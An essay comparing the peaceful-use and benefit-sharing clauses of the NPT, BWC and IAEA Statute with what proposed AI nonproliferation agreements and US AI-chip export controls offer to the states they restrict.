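# Access to peaceful uses and benefit sharing in AI nonproliferation proposals

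## What the nuclear and biological weapons treaties offered in return for restraint

Dual-use technologies have civilian uses but can also be used in weapons or cause catastrophic harm. Agreements that restrict them sometimes promise the civilian technology, or help in using it, to states that accept the limits. Diplomats call this access to peaceful uses. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) more often use the term benefit sharing, which also includes money earned from the technology. An agreement that offers access in return for limits is an access bargain.

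A number of AI proposals would keep the most advanced systems, or the chips they run on, away from some states, which raises the question of what those states would get in return. The two obvious precedents are the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972. Both specify what states get for agreeing not to build the weapons, but the wording commits suppliers to less than one might expect.

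### What NPT members give and get

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify. All others join as non-nuclear-weapon states and take on most of the treaty's obligations.

Under Article II of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to make, receive or otherwise acquire them, or to accept help in making them. Under Article III, these states also accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. The safeguards cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept such inspections.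 Canada's delegate told the negotiators in 1968 that his government would have preferred a safeguards article that applied to everyone, but that it could accept the compromise.

Part of what the non-nuclear states got in return is Article VI, a promise by every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It has no deadline beyond "an early date" and requires no result. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*

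 credits Mexico with the first draft and holds that the article would not have existed without pressure from the non-nuclear states. Even so, the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, judges that it fell far short of what most of them wanted in exchange for Article II.

The promise of access is in Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose two paragraphs have quite different effects. Under the first, nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II. This requires almost nothing of a supplier. A government with reactors to sell does not have to sell any, but it cannot argue that the treaty itself forbids another member to build one.

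The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves open how far the right to peaceful nuclear energy extends. Enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel can each produce reactor fuel or material for a bomb. Carl Robichaud points out in the magazine Asterisk that the treaty's leeway on peaceful uses may extend to national plants of both kinds, so a state could come very close to a weapon without breaking any of its obligations. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, a State Department analyst warned as the treaty neared approval that a state could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then withdraw, which Article X permits on three months' notice.

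The second paragraph of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses, and gives them the right to take part in it. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop peaceful applications further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon member states and with regard for the needs of developing areas. But the treaty sets no quantity, price or schedule, and it gives no body the job of deciding whether a supplier has done enough. A government that sells a research reactor but refuses to sell an enrichment plant can plausibly claim to have complied. The buyer can complain at a review conference, which members may hold every five years.

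The treaty also does not reserve the benefit for members. Article IV uses the word "especially", not "only". Article III(2) forbids parties to supply nuclear material, or the special equipment for making it, to *any* non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. Under that wording, a state could stay outside the treaty and still buy fuel if it accepted inspection of what it bought, which considerably weakens Article IV as a reason to join.

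Article V contains a further benefit, now of only historical interest. In the 1960s some governments expected to use nuclear explosions for civil engineering, but the treaty denied non-nuclear states the devices. Article V therefore promised these states the benefits of such explosions through an international body, without discrimination and at a charge that excluded research costs. The wording grew out of a Mexican proposal. The draft in the National Security Archive's *The Mexican Amendments* also barred suppliers from withholding the service because of "extraneous considerations", a phrase the final text omitted. Argentina and Brazil wanted to keep the right to carry out peaceful explosions of their own. *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* (García Robles, 1968) records that both said they would not support a treaty that prohibited such explosions.

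Article V was the NPT's most specific promise of a benefit, with rules on price and an international channel of supply, but no state ever received an explosion under it. The promise lost its value as interest in peaceful nuclear explosions faded. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, would prohibit every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose.

### From Atoms for Peace to the text of 1968

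The idea of sharing atomic energy is older than the NPT. Shaker (1980), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, traces efforts to prevent the spread of the bomb back to the Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in 1946. The plan, which failed, would have given an international authority ownership or management of every dangerous atomic activity and a duty to foster the beneficial ones.

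In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the leading atomic powers contribute uranium and fissionable material (material that can sustain a nuclear reaction) from their stockpiles to a new international agency. The agency would guard the material and put it to use in medicine, agriculture and generating electricity for "power-starved areas". Eisenhower did not at this stage ask recipients to renounce nuclear weapons in return. He saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without the suspicions that any attempt at worldwide inspection would raise. The restraint he sought was from the great powers, whose contributions would begin to reduce their own stockpiles.

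The Statute of the IAEA, which opened for signature on 26 October 1956 and took effect the following July, set the conditions for peaceful nuclear assistance. The agency was to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to "peace, health and prosperity" and ensure, as far as it could, that its help served no military purpose. A member that wants a reactor or a research project asks the agency for materials, equipment or services. The Board of Governors considers whether the project is sound, whether the member could obtain the supplies by itself, and what the poorer regions need. If the Board approves, the member signs an agreement that rules out military use and admits inspectors, who may at all times see the relevant places and data and question the people involved. A member that breaks the agreement and does not correct the breach can lose the assistance, and the agency can withdraw materials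 already supplied. The agency may not attach political, economic or military conditions that are incompatible with the Statute.

These rules apply only once the agency has the material. Article IX lets members make available whatever quantities of fissionable material "they deem advisable". No member has to offer any, but a member that does must deliver it on request and cannot choose which project receives it.

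The Statute also tied safeguards to assistance. A state accepted inspection of the projects for which it received help, and of any others it asked to have inspected. Under the NPT, non-nuclear members accept inspection of everything they have, whether or not anyone has helped them, and the help is a separate promise. The value of that promise therefore depended heavily on how firmly the drafters worded it.

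A 1965 General Assembly resolution set five principles for negotiating the nuclear treaty. One was an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Shaker, who was in the Egyptian delegation during the talks, treats peaceful uses, peaceful explosions and security guarantees as the three parts of that balance. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts in August 1967 and again in January 1968, then a joint draft on 11 March.

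Early versions of Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered little. One draft, in a State Department cable held by the National Security Archive, gave parties only a right to participate in the exchange of scientific and technological information. It did not require anyone to facilitate that exchange, and it did not mention equipment or materials.

Two delegations at the Geneva talks raised these points. Nigeria's ambassador, Sule Kolo, asked for a more definite undertaking to facilitate the exchange. Italy proposed a sentence to protect every party's right to acquire fissionable material and equipment for using it. William Foster answered for the United States on 13 March 1968 and accepted neither amendment (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting*, 1968). He conceded to Kolo that the sentence on the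 exchange contained "a right to participate in and not a commitment to facilitate" it. But he argued that the next sentence already obliged the parties to co-operate, and that such an obligation had to be general. He told the Italians that the duty to co-operate included supplying nuclear materials, and that Article III(3), under which safeguards must avoid hampering members' economic development and nuclear trade, met the rest of their concern.

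The final text nevertheless includes the commitment to facilitate exchange that Kolo had asked for, and it extends the exchange to equipment and materials, which partly meets the Italian proposal. The change came after the debate had moved to the General Assembly in New York. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum for Presidential Approval* (1968) records that in April the Mexican president had told his delegation to seek changes that would widen support for the treaty. The Latin American states drew up a set of modifications, and García Robles reported in June that the two superpowers had accepted some of them. Washington had tried to prevent the Mexican amendments, but only partly succeeded, according to the National Security Archive. *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, a history of the negotiations, dates the acceptance of several amendments "to meet the wishes of nonnuclear states"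 to the last weeks before the text became final.

A trace of the weaker draft seems to survive in the preamble, whose passage on peaceful uses is narrower than Article IV. It covers only the exchange of scientific information, in which parties are "entitled to participate", and nobody has a duty to make that exchange happen. *Understanding the Text of the Treaty*, a guide from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, nevertheless describes the passage as a restatement of Article IV.

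*Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* finds that the negotiators paid relatively little attention to Articles IV and VI. The British government was most concerned about nuclear sharing within NATO, the treaty's core prohibitions and the future role of safeguards. This is a reason for caution about accounts that treat Article IV as the concession that secured the treaty. But Britain had nuclear weapons and a nuclear industry, so its files are a poor guide to what mattered to countries such as Nigeria or Mexico. The would-be recipients probably cared much more than the suppliers about Article IV's promise of peaceful nuclear cooperation, and the suppliers could probably concede it because the wording stayed general. Whether nuclear assistance then led states to join the treaty is a separate question.

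### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC, which took effect in 1975, requires every member to give up biological weapons. This includes the great powers, so there is no privileged class for other members to resent, but the treaty still has a sharing clause. In NTI's copy of the convention, Article X opens with almost the same wording as the NPT. Members promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful use of biological agents and toxins, and each has a right to take part in that exchange. The commitment Foster had declined to give in March 1968 had become standard treaty language within four years. Parties in a position to do so must also co-operate in applying biology to disease prevention and other peaceful purposes.

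The second paragraph of Article X requires members to implement the convention in a way that avoids hampering their economic or technological development, or international co-operation in peaceful biology. This too is modelled on the NPT, where the equivalent words in Article III(3) limit how inspectors work. The BWC has no inspectors, so the duty applies to whatever members do to implement the convention. A state that cannot buy the equipment it wants will naturally cite this duty when a supplier gives the convention as the reason.

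The supplier will cite Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bars members from transferring biological weapons, or the agents and equipment for them, to anyone, and from helping anyone make them. But Article I defines the forbidden agents largely by purpose, prohibiting members from holding types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful uses. A fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon. Selling one to an honest vaccine plant is the kind of exchange that Article X promises, but the same sale may amount to the assistance that Article III prohibits if the plant is a front.

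A uranium exporter may also doubt a buyer's intentions, but the NPT gives it a test by allowing the sale only under safeguards. The BWC has no equivalent. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the convention relies on members' commitments and voluntary exchanges of information, with no central body comparable to the IAEA and no formal inspection process. Each exporting government therefore has to judge the buyer for itself. Cautious exporters will refuse doubtful orders, because a mistaken sale could breach a flat prohibition, whereas a mistaken refusal only falls short of an exchange that the treaty requires to be the "fullest possible". They can defend such refusals on the same grounds, and members have argued over roughly this issue ever since.

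### Four kinds of access

These clauses differ in what a state can object to when it does not get the technology. Under a **right not to be hindered**, it can object if others obstruct its efforts, but not if they decline to help. Under a **duty to assist**, it can also object if a capable supplier does nothing. Under **access conditional on safeguards**, a state must accept inspections and can lose the technology if it breaks the terms. Under **access at the supplier's discretion**, a state has no grounds to object to a refusal.

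| Clause | Kind of access | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms for Peace speech | Supplier's discretion | How much each power contributes |
| IAEA Statute, Article IX | Supplier's discretion | Whether members offer any material |
| IAEA Statute, Articles XI and XII | Conditional on safeguards | Whether the agency has anything to allocate |
| NPT, Article III(2) | Conditional on safeguards | Permits safeguarded supply without requiring it |
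| NPT, Article III(3) | Right not to be hindered | When inspection becomes a hindrance |
| NPT, Article IV(1) | Right not to be hindered | Whether it covers enrichment and reprocessing |
| NPT, Article IV(2) | Duty to assist | Amount, price and type of technology |
| NPT, Article V | Duty to assist | Lapsed without use |
| BWC, Article X(1) | Duty to assist | Amount, and how to reconcile it with Article III |
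| BWC, Article X(2) | Right not to be hindered | Whether export controls count as hampering |

The table classifies each clause by its wording, but a clause can work differently in practice. BWC Article X(1) is written as a duty to assist, but because Article III leaves each exporter to judge its customers, it works much more like access at the supplier's discretion. The same could happen to NPT Article IV(2), though safeguards at least give nuclear suppliers a reason to approve exports.

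The same four kinds apply to AI, and *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adapts Eisenhower's scheme to it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Compute is the processing power, mainly from specialised AI chips, that trains and runs them. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Under hosted access, the model or the chips stay with the provider, which can monitor use and end it. O'Keefe warns that a state might abandon an agreement and keep the compute and weights it had received. The IAEA can at least demand its uranium back, but a state that returns model weights may have kept a copy.

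## What proposed AI agreements offer the states they restrict

Several of the best-known proposals to restrict advanced AI offer benefits to the states that accept limits, but most give no one a firm duty to deliver them. Some other proposals offer these states nothing in return, which makes them resemble the NPT without Article IV.

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement of fifteen articles with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under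 which a state could import large quantities of the best AI chips only if it regulated frontier AI to an agreed standard. The newest text is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched in September.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is a national security strategy, not a draft agreement, but nonproliferation is one of its three parts. Benefit sharing is a central purpose of two other proposals: O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* and the Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues (2023) describe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*.

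| Proposal | What it restricts | Whom it restricts | What it offers | Kind of access | Who pays and decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | AI chips and model weights | Terrorists and other rogue actors; rival states, through the threat of sabotage | Nothing in return for restraint | None | No common fund; each power decides for itself |
| Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored chips | All states, and non-members most tightly | Continued use of existing AI, exemptions for narrow AI, easier chip purchases | Conditional on safeguards; models at the owner's discretion | Buyers pay for chips; the United States and China decide |
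| Belfield | Exports of large quantities of the best AI chips | States that do not meet agreed safeguards | Permission to buy chips; an agency with a mandate to share benefits | Conditional on safeguards | Buyers pay for chips, and the agency has no named funder; exporting states decide |
| President of the Republic of Finland | Release of untested frontier models | Companies | Scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | Supplier's discretion, since the text is not binding | No named payer; governments decide |
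| O'Keefe | Unsafe frontier AI, and exports that would help non-members undercut the rules | Developers in member states, and non-members | A share in the benefits of safe frontier AI | Duty to assist | Members, in amounts left open |
| Ho and colleagues | Nothing by itself | Nobody directly | AI systems for underserved societies | Conditional, if tied to rules | A partnership of governments and companies |

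One of the six proposals offers nothing, and the MIRI draft offers mainly exemptions and permissions. Belfield's agreement offers a conditional benefit, and the Collaborative would too if its members tied access to rules. O'Keefe proposes a general duty to share, and the Call states a nonbinding aim. None of the six requires a named payer to provide a stated amount.

The sample favours prominent or unusually detailed texts, and the Collaborative was included because it has an access element, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such offers are in general.

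The proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang is the only one that offers nothing in return for its restrictions. This is partly justified because its nonproliferation measures are aimed mainly at terrorists, whom nobody would propose compensating for going without AI. They expect rival great powers to hold back because each could sabotage the other's projects, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. But chip controls strict enough to stop smuggling also affect ordinary buyers in countries that threaten nobody, and those are the buyers to whom a promise of access would matter.

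### What a state would get from the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while it trains a model. Runs above 10²² FLOP would require approval. These limits are low enough to prohibit a repeat of the training run for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

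If Kenya joined such an agreement, its universities and companies could keep their AI chips, but any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. If inspectors required the owners to move a cluster, they would still own it and could use it remotely.

Kenyans could also go on running existing models. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had released the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that no agreement could now stop people using those released models. Their proposal would limit further training of such models to 10²³ FLOP, which would allow small modifications but not large ones.

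Training new models would be harder. A laboratory with sixteen H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week without telling anyone. Anything larger would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, Kenya would need an exemption from the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's secretariat. Candidates in the draft include safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director-general deems safe. Exemptions could also give medium-sized runs in these fields a presumption of approval. The United States and China could each veto any exemption.

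Under the draft, research on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal and members should encourage it, but the draft provides no funding for this.

If Kenya wanted more chips, Article VI would make the purchase easier. Sales between members carry a presumption of approval, so the technical body would normally allow them after two weeks' notice. This removes a legal obstacle, but it does not oblige Nvidia to sell or anyone to lend Kenya the money. The same article also lets the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, cap the world's annual production of AI chips. The cap should allow for replacing old chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". A country with few chips would then have to bid for a limited supply against countries that already had plenty, and it would probably be outbid. *Toward a global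 regime for compute governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Pause Button" regime that also includes production caps, so it would face the same problem.

Transfers of chip-making equipment have no presumption of approval, and the Executive Council would have to agree unanimously to each one, because Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. The draft also restricts research on better chips and on how to manufacture them. As a member, Kenya could buy AI chips, but it would have great difficulty learning to make them.

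Membership also would not bring access to other countries' models. The technical body may test models that members train, but under Article XIII this testing gives other members no access unless the owner agrees. A Kenyan hospital that wanted to use a closed American model would still depend on the company's terms.

Scher and colleagues describe the ability to make and own chips without a "protective response from other states" as a positive incentive to join. These responses, which they call Protective Actions, include cyber operations, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on facilities used to develop superintelligence. One benefit of joining is therefore avoiding pressure that the other members would themselves apply.

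Under the draft, a country that did not join would face a presumption of denial when buying AI chips. It would also need authorisation to buy other advanced chips, a category broad enough to include the processors in current phones. These restrictions could do it serious harm. However, the draft does not stop non-members from renting AI chips in member countries or using models over the internet, although its commentary notes that members could forbid both. Joining might therefore change little about how a country with very few AI chips uses AI. A country with large data centres to keep supplied has a much stronger incentive to join.

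A member outside the Executive Council would also have little say over these terms. Amendments take effect when the Council agrees on them, and it need not adopt changes that other members recommend. Access under the draft also remains conditional on safeguards. If the technical body decides that it cannot verify what some chips are doing, the owner must switch them off. A state that wants to leave must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment.

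The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which gave smaller states more. Every member had one vote in a conference that set policy and adopted the budget, and ten of the fifteen seats on the Executive Council were elective. If a developer asked to train a medium-sized model and the agency did not answer within thirty days, the developer could go ahead, unless the agency had asked for more time. States could also make voluntary contributions to help members build capacity, including for "beneficial uses of safe AI".

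The funding article in the later draft has no such clause. It covers only the regular budget, which the members of the Executive Council pay. Kenya would therefore not have to pay a subscription, but the draft also removes one way richer members might have sent money. The earlier clause was optional, so Kenya would still have depended on donors under it.

Outside the articles, Scher and colleagues suggest that members could attract other states with security and "access to AI infrastructure for allowed use", and use economic sanctions where stronger incentives prove necessary. An appendix sketches a possible route to the agreement. One early stage includes pooled resources that would let countries benefit from AI without paying for a full programme of their own. The articles make neither idea an obligation.

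### Permission to use AI and help in getting it

The MIRI draft permits a fairly wide range of AI activity but offers states almost no help with it. The NPT covers permission and help separately, in the two paragraphs of Article IV, so a proposal that includes only permission offers at most half of the nuclear bargain.

Scher and colleagues modelled the preamble of their proposed AI agreement on the NPT's, and they quote its principle that the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology should be available to all parties. But their own preamble uses the phrase "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI, which covers only access that a state already has.

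Permission to keep using AI is still a benefit to the restricted states, but granting it makes the agreement less safe. Scher and colleagues considered banning the production of new AI chips, and even destroying the existing ones. Either would make the agreement harder to break, since a violator would first need to build a chip industry, which might take a decade or more if the existing supply chain were gone as well. They decided against both, partly because the chips have harmless uses. In effect, they accept a shorter warning time so that people can keep using AI, and it seems fair to count that as a concession.

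But the concession is worth most to the United States, China and other countries with many chips and models. These countries also give up the most, which could justify the imbalance. Kenya has no frontier developer to shut down, but it may still expect something in return because it would be giving up the option of having one, possibly for decades, and governments tend to value options. Nigeria was not close to building a nuclear weapon in 1968, but its ambassador still wanted a firmer promise of nuclear co-operation.

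The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, also bases its main restrictions on a compute threshold. Developers above it would have to accept audits, and a network of government safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. Smaller projects would be exempt from this oversight, which would protect a small country's existing AI work but would not supply any country with chips or models.

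### Belfield's conditional chip exports

Belfield proposes using the controls that the United States and its allies already place on AI chip exports to reward good behaviour. An International AI Agency would develop safeguards for frontier AI and monitor compliance. The parties to the Secure Chips Agreement would then export large quantities of state-of-the-art chips only to states that complied. A state that failed could try again, and the exporters would reassess it. He suggests that governments could also prevent companies that refused oversight from accumulating such chips.

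The restriction covers few chips. Belfield cites an estimate that state-of-the-art AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and less than one in 400,000 of all chips. He also raises the possibility of selling states that could not buy these chips a version with limited networking, which would be difficult to combine into the large clusters that frontier training requires.

Belfield models what he calls "an NPT for AI" on Article III of the NPT, which permits supply under inspection but does not require it. Such permission is much more valuable to rich states than to poor ones. He expects that large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia could resent losing access because they lacked an effective regulatory regime, which suggests that they would have a reason to set one up. A poor state could pass every inspection and still be unable to afford the chips.

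The benefit also has to be renewed, because new generations of chips make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months. A buyer that wants to stay near the frontier must keep buying from the exporters. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because states cannot stock up and then abandon the rules. For the buyer, it means the exporters can reconsider its access with each new generation.

The agency Belfield proposes would have the same two tasks as the IAEA, spreading the benefits of the technology and guarding against its misuse. He suggests going well beyond permission to buy: the agency could help states acquire skills and computing infrastructure, and states could agree on joint priorities for AI projects that serve the public good. But his plan for setting up the agency has five phases, from the first government evaluations of frontier models to trial inspections of data centres.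 None of these is a benefit-sharing programme, and he does not say who would fund one.

Belfield argued in 2024 that the existing controls cut China off from advanced chips altogether, whereas his proposed agreement would let it regain access by showing that it complied. Compared with a free market in chips, the agreement would be a new restriction, so it would benefit only a state that is already under controls or expects to be.

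Even China may see little of this benefit in practice. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, given the general antagonism between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. An agency could in principle certify a non-member, but it seems very unlikely that China would admit inspectors from a body that had excluded it, or that the United States would accept their report if China did.

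He anticipates the complaint that this divides the world unfairly, as critics say of the NPT. He answers that the controls already exist, have support from both American parties and will continue whatever anyone thinks of his proposal. This is a reasonable argument for offering conditional access rather than refusing it outright, but it does not show that conditional access would be enough to make states want to join, particularly those the controls had not previously hindered.

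### The Finnish and Norwegian call

The Call is a political statement of about a page. It asks companies for transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before they deploy a model, and asks governments to co-ordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore creating an international institution. None of these measures would cut off a state's access to AI. The statement is not binding, creates no agency, and does not specify the thresholds that would trigger intervention (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

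Twenty-two leaders had signed the text when the President of the Republic of Finland published it on 21 September. They included the presidents of Kenya, South Africa and Kazakhstan and the leaders of Germany, Canada and the European Commission. The United States and China, the states with the most to share, had not signed, so they had not made even an informal promise to share.

The signatories mention access twice. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", a condition that would be met if the gap stayed as it is. They also ask governments and regional organisations to ensure that countries in all regions have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Most of the MIRI draft contains no such request for help, but the help requested here is for assessing AI systems. It might well be valuable, because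 a government that cannot evaluate AI has to trust the seller. It could enable Kenya to test a model before a ministry adopted it, but it would not supply the model or the chips to run it.

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Under the Call, the institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems crossed capability thresholds, but it would have no equivalent of the IAEA's task of spreading the benefits of nuclear technology. The Call only asks states to explore the idea, so they could still add such a task in negotiation, and signatories such as Kenya would have an interest in asking for it.

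### Proposals that promise to share

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* makes benefit sharing a basic commitment. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out. They would also work together to prevent non-members from undercutting these commitments. The sharing commitment is much closer to the second paragraph of Article IV than anything in the MIRI draft, though like that paragraph it doesn't specify how much members must share.

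Ho and colleagues propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, an international partnership of governments and companies that would develop or acquire advanced AI systems and distribute them to societies the market serves badly. This could help states that couldn't afford chips even if they were allowed to buy them. The Collaborative would not itself restrict any state, so it would be an access bargain only if states had to accept rules in order to benefit. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) discuss such conditional access as one option in a survey of possible institutions.

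The most concrete figure comes from France. Belfield reports that Anne Bouverot, who headed the AI summit France was preparing when he wrote, called for a €500 million international fund for public-interest AI. She also wanted a "1% AI" solidarity mechanism to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, and a World AI Organization to define binding standards for AI systems and their auditing. Together, these proposals contain most of what a funded access bargain would need. But Belfield presents them as separate initiatives and describes no requirement that recipients accept the standards in return for the money.

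## Export controls on AI chips and models

Belfield could take chip controls as given because the United States has run them since 2022 without a treaty. They are supply-side controls, meaning that the supplier limits exports without the recipients' agreement. At present they affect what countries can buy far more than any of the draft agreements do. Under some of these controls, Washington has offered better access in return for good behaviour, but it set the terms and kept the power to change them.

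### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs the licensing system. An exporter first checks whether the item is on BIS's list of controlled goods, which has one entry for AI chips above certain performance levels and another for the computers and servers that contain them. A slower chip may fall outside both entries and need no licence.

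Whether an exporter needs a licence also depends on the destination. American regulations sort countries into groups, and the most restricted group consists of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The location of the buyer's headquarters matters too, so an exporter needs a licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany, but not to sell the same chip to a German company.

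If a sale needs a licence, BIS judges the application by a published standard: a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or, between the two, case-by-case review, which gives officials the most discretion. Licence exceptions allow sales to certain buyers or in certain quantities without an application.

BIS can add a chip to the list, move a country to a different group, raise the standard or withdraw an exception. It often does so through an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comment period ends. The latest one took effect three days after its release, with sixty days for comments. It also lets BIS tell an individual company that it needs a licence for specified items, according to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale.

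A member of the NPT has consented to its limits and can at least complain at a review conference that suppliers are neglecting Article IV. In an export licensing system, by contrast, the exporter is the applicant and the buyer's government is not a party to the process. That government's access is at the supplier state's discretion, even where the supplier state publishes detailed criteria.

A state that has signed no agreement is free to design its own chips, buy Chinese ones, or train any model it likes on the hardware it already has. An export licence can prohibit a particular buyer from using a particular chip for military purposes, but it doesn't commit the buyer's government to any limit on AI.

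### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS released its first broad controls on AI chips on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and applied mainly to China and Macau. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) explains that the controls also restricted some dealings by Americans anywhere in the world, even when the goods were outside US jurisdiction.

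The government imposed the controls for military reasons. Bureau of Industry and Security statements describe the aim as restricting China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture those critical for military advantage. There is a strong case for denying access to the chips, because chips that train a customer-service model can also train one that finds targets, analyses intercepted messages or helps to design weapons, and the seller cannot tell from the order which kind the buyer will train. Nobody inspects computation as the IAEA inspects uranium, so an exporter that sells on a promise of peaceful use has to rely on the buyer's word, and the buyer will already have the chips if the promise turns out to be false.

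A year later BIS tightened the rules. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) reports that it changed the technical test for controlled chips and extended the licence requirement to 43 countries. BIS had seen Chinese entities obtain restricted goods through third countries, so the controls now also covered Vietnam, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and others. This was sensible for security, since a ban achieves little if buyers can avoid it by going through another country. But some of these states lost unrestricted access largely because of what Chinese buyers might do on their territory, without having agreed to the change or receiving anything in return.

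### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that extended chip licensing to most of the world. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the rule would keep the most advanced AI from adversaries while the United States continued to "broadly share the benefits with partner countries" (Semafor, *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence*, 2025). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, called the rule "unprecedented and misguided" and denied that it would improve American security.

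Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries. A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions. Countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, stayed cut off. Everyone else fell into a large middle group, where companies could obtain chips by several routes:

| Route for the middle group | Quantity | Condition |
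|---|---|---|
| Small orders | About 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips per company per year | No licence needed |
| National cap | The equivalent of 50,000 H100s per country, 2025 to 2027 | Exports within the cap |
| Raised national cap | Up to twice as many | An agreement between the buyer's government and the United States |
| Trusted cloud companies | Up to 7% of a company's AI computing power in any one country | Strict security and reporting, with limits on the total held outside the US and close allies |

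These were generous quantities for a country with little AI infrastructure. Kenya was in the middle group, and a Kenyan university could have imported over a hundred times the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. At the price Scher and colleagues give, 1,700 H100s would have cost more than $50 million, so the university would have run out of money long before it reached its allowance. The caps would have mattered to India, which the Carnegie Endowment expected to reach its limit quickly, and to Gulf states wanting to host very large data centres.

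The rule required the largest clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries, regardless of the security an operator offered. Companies could not store the weights of models trained on these clusters in embargoed countries. They could export the weights only to entities headquartered in the United States or an allied country, and only under strict cybersecurity standards.

This arrangement resembles an access bargain. A data-centre company that met American security standards could install more chips than one that did not, and a government that reached an agreement with Washington could double its country's cap. The Carnegie Endowment describes the purpose as encouraging other governments to adopt US technology standards and protections in exchange for chips. Belfield proposes a similar exchange.

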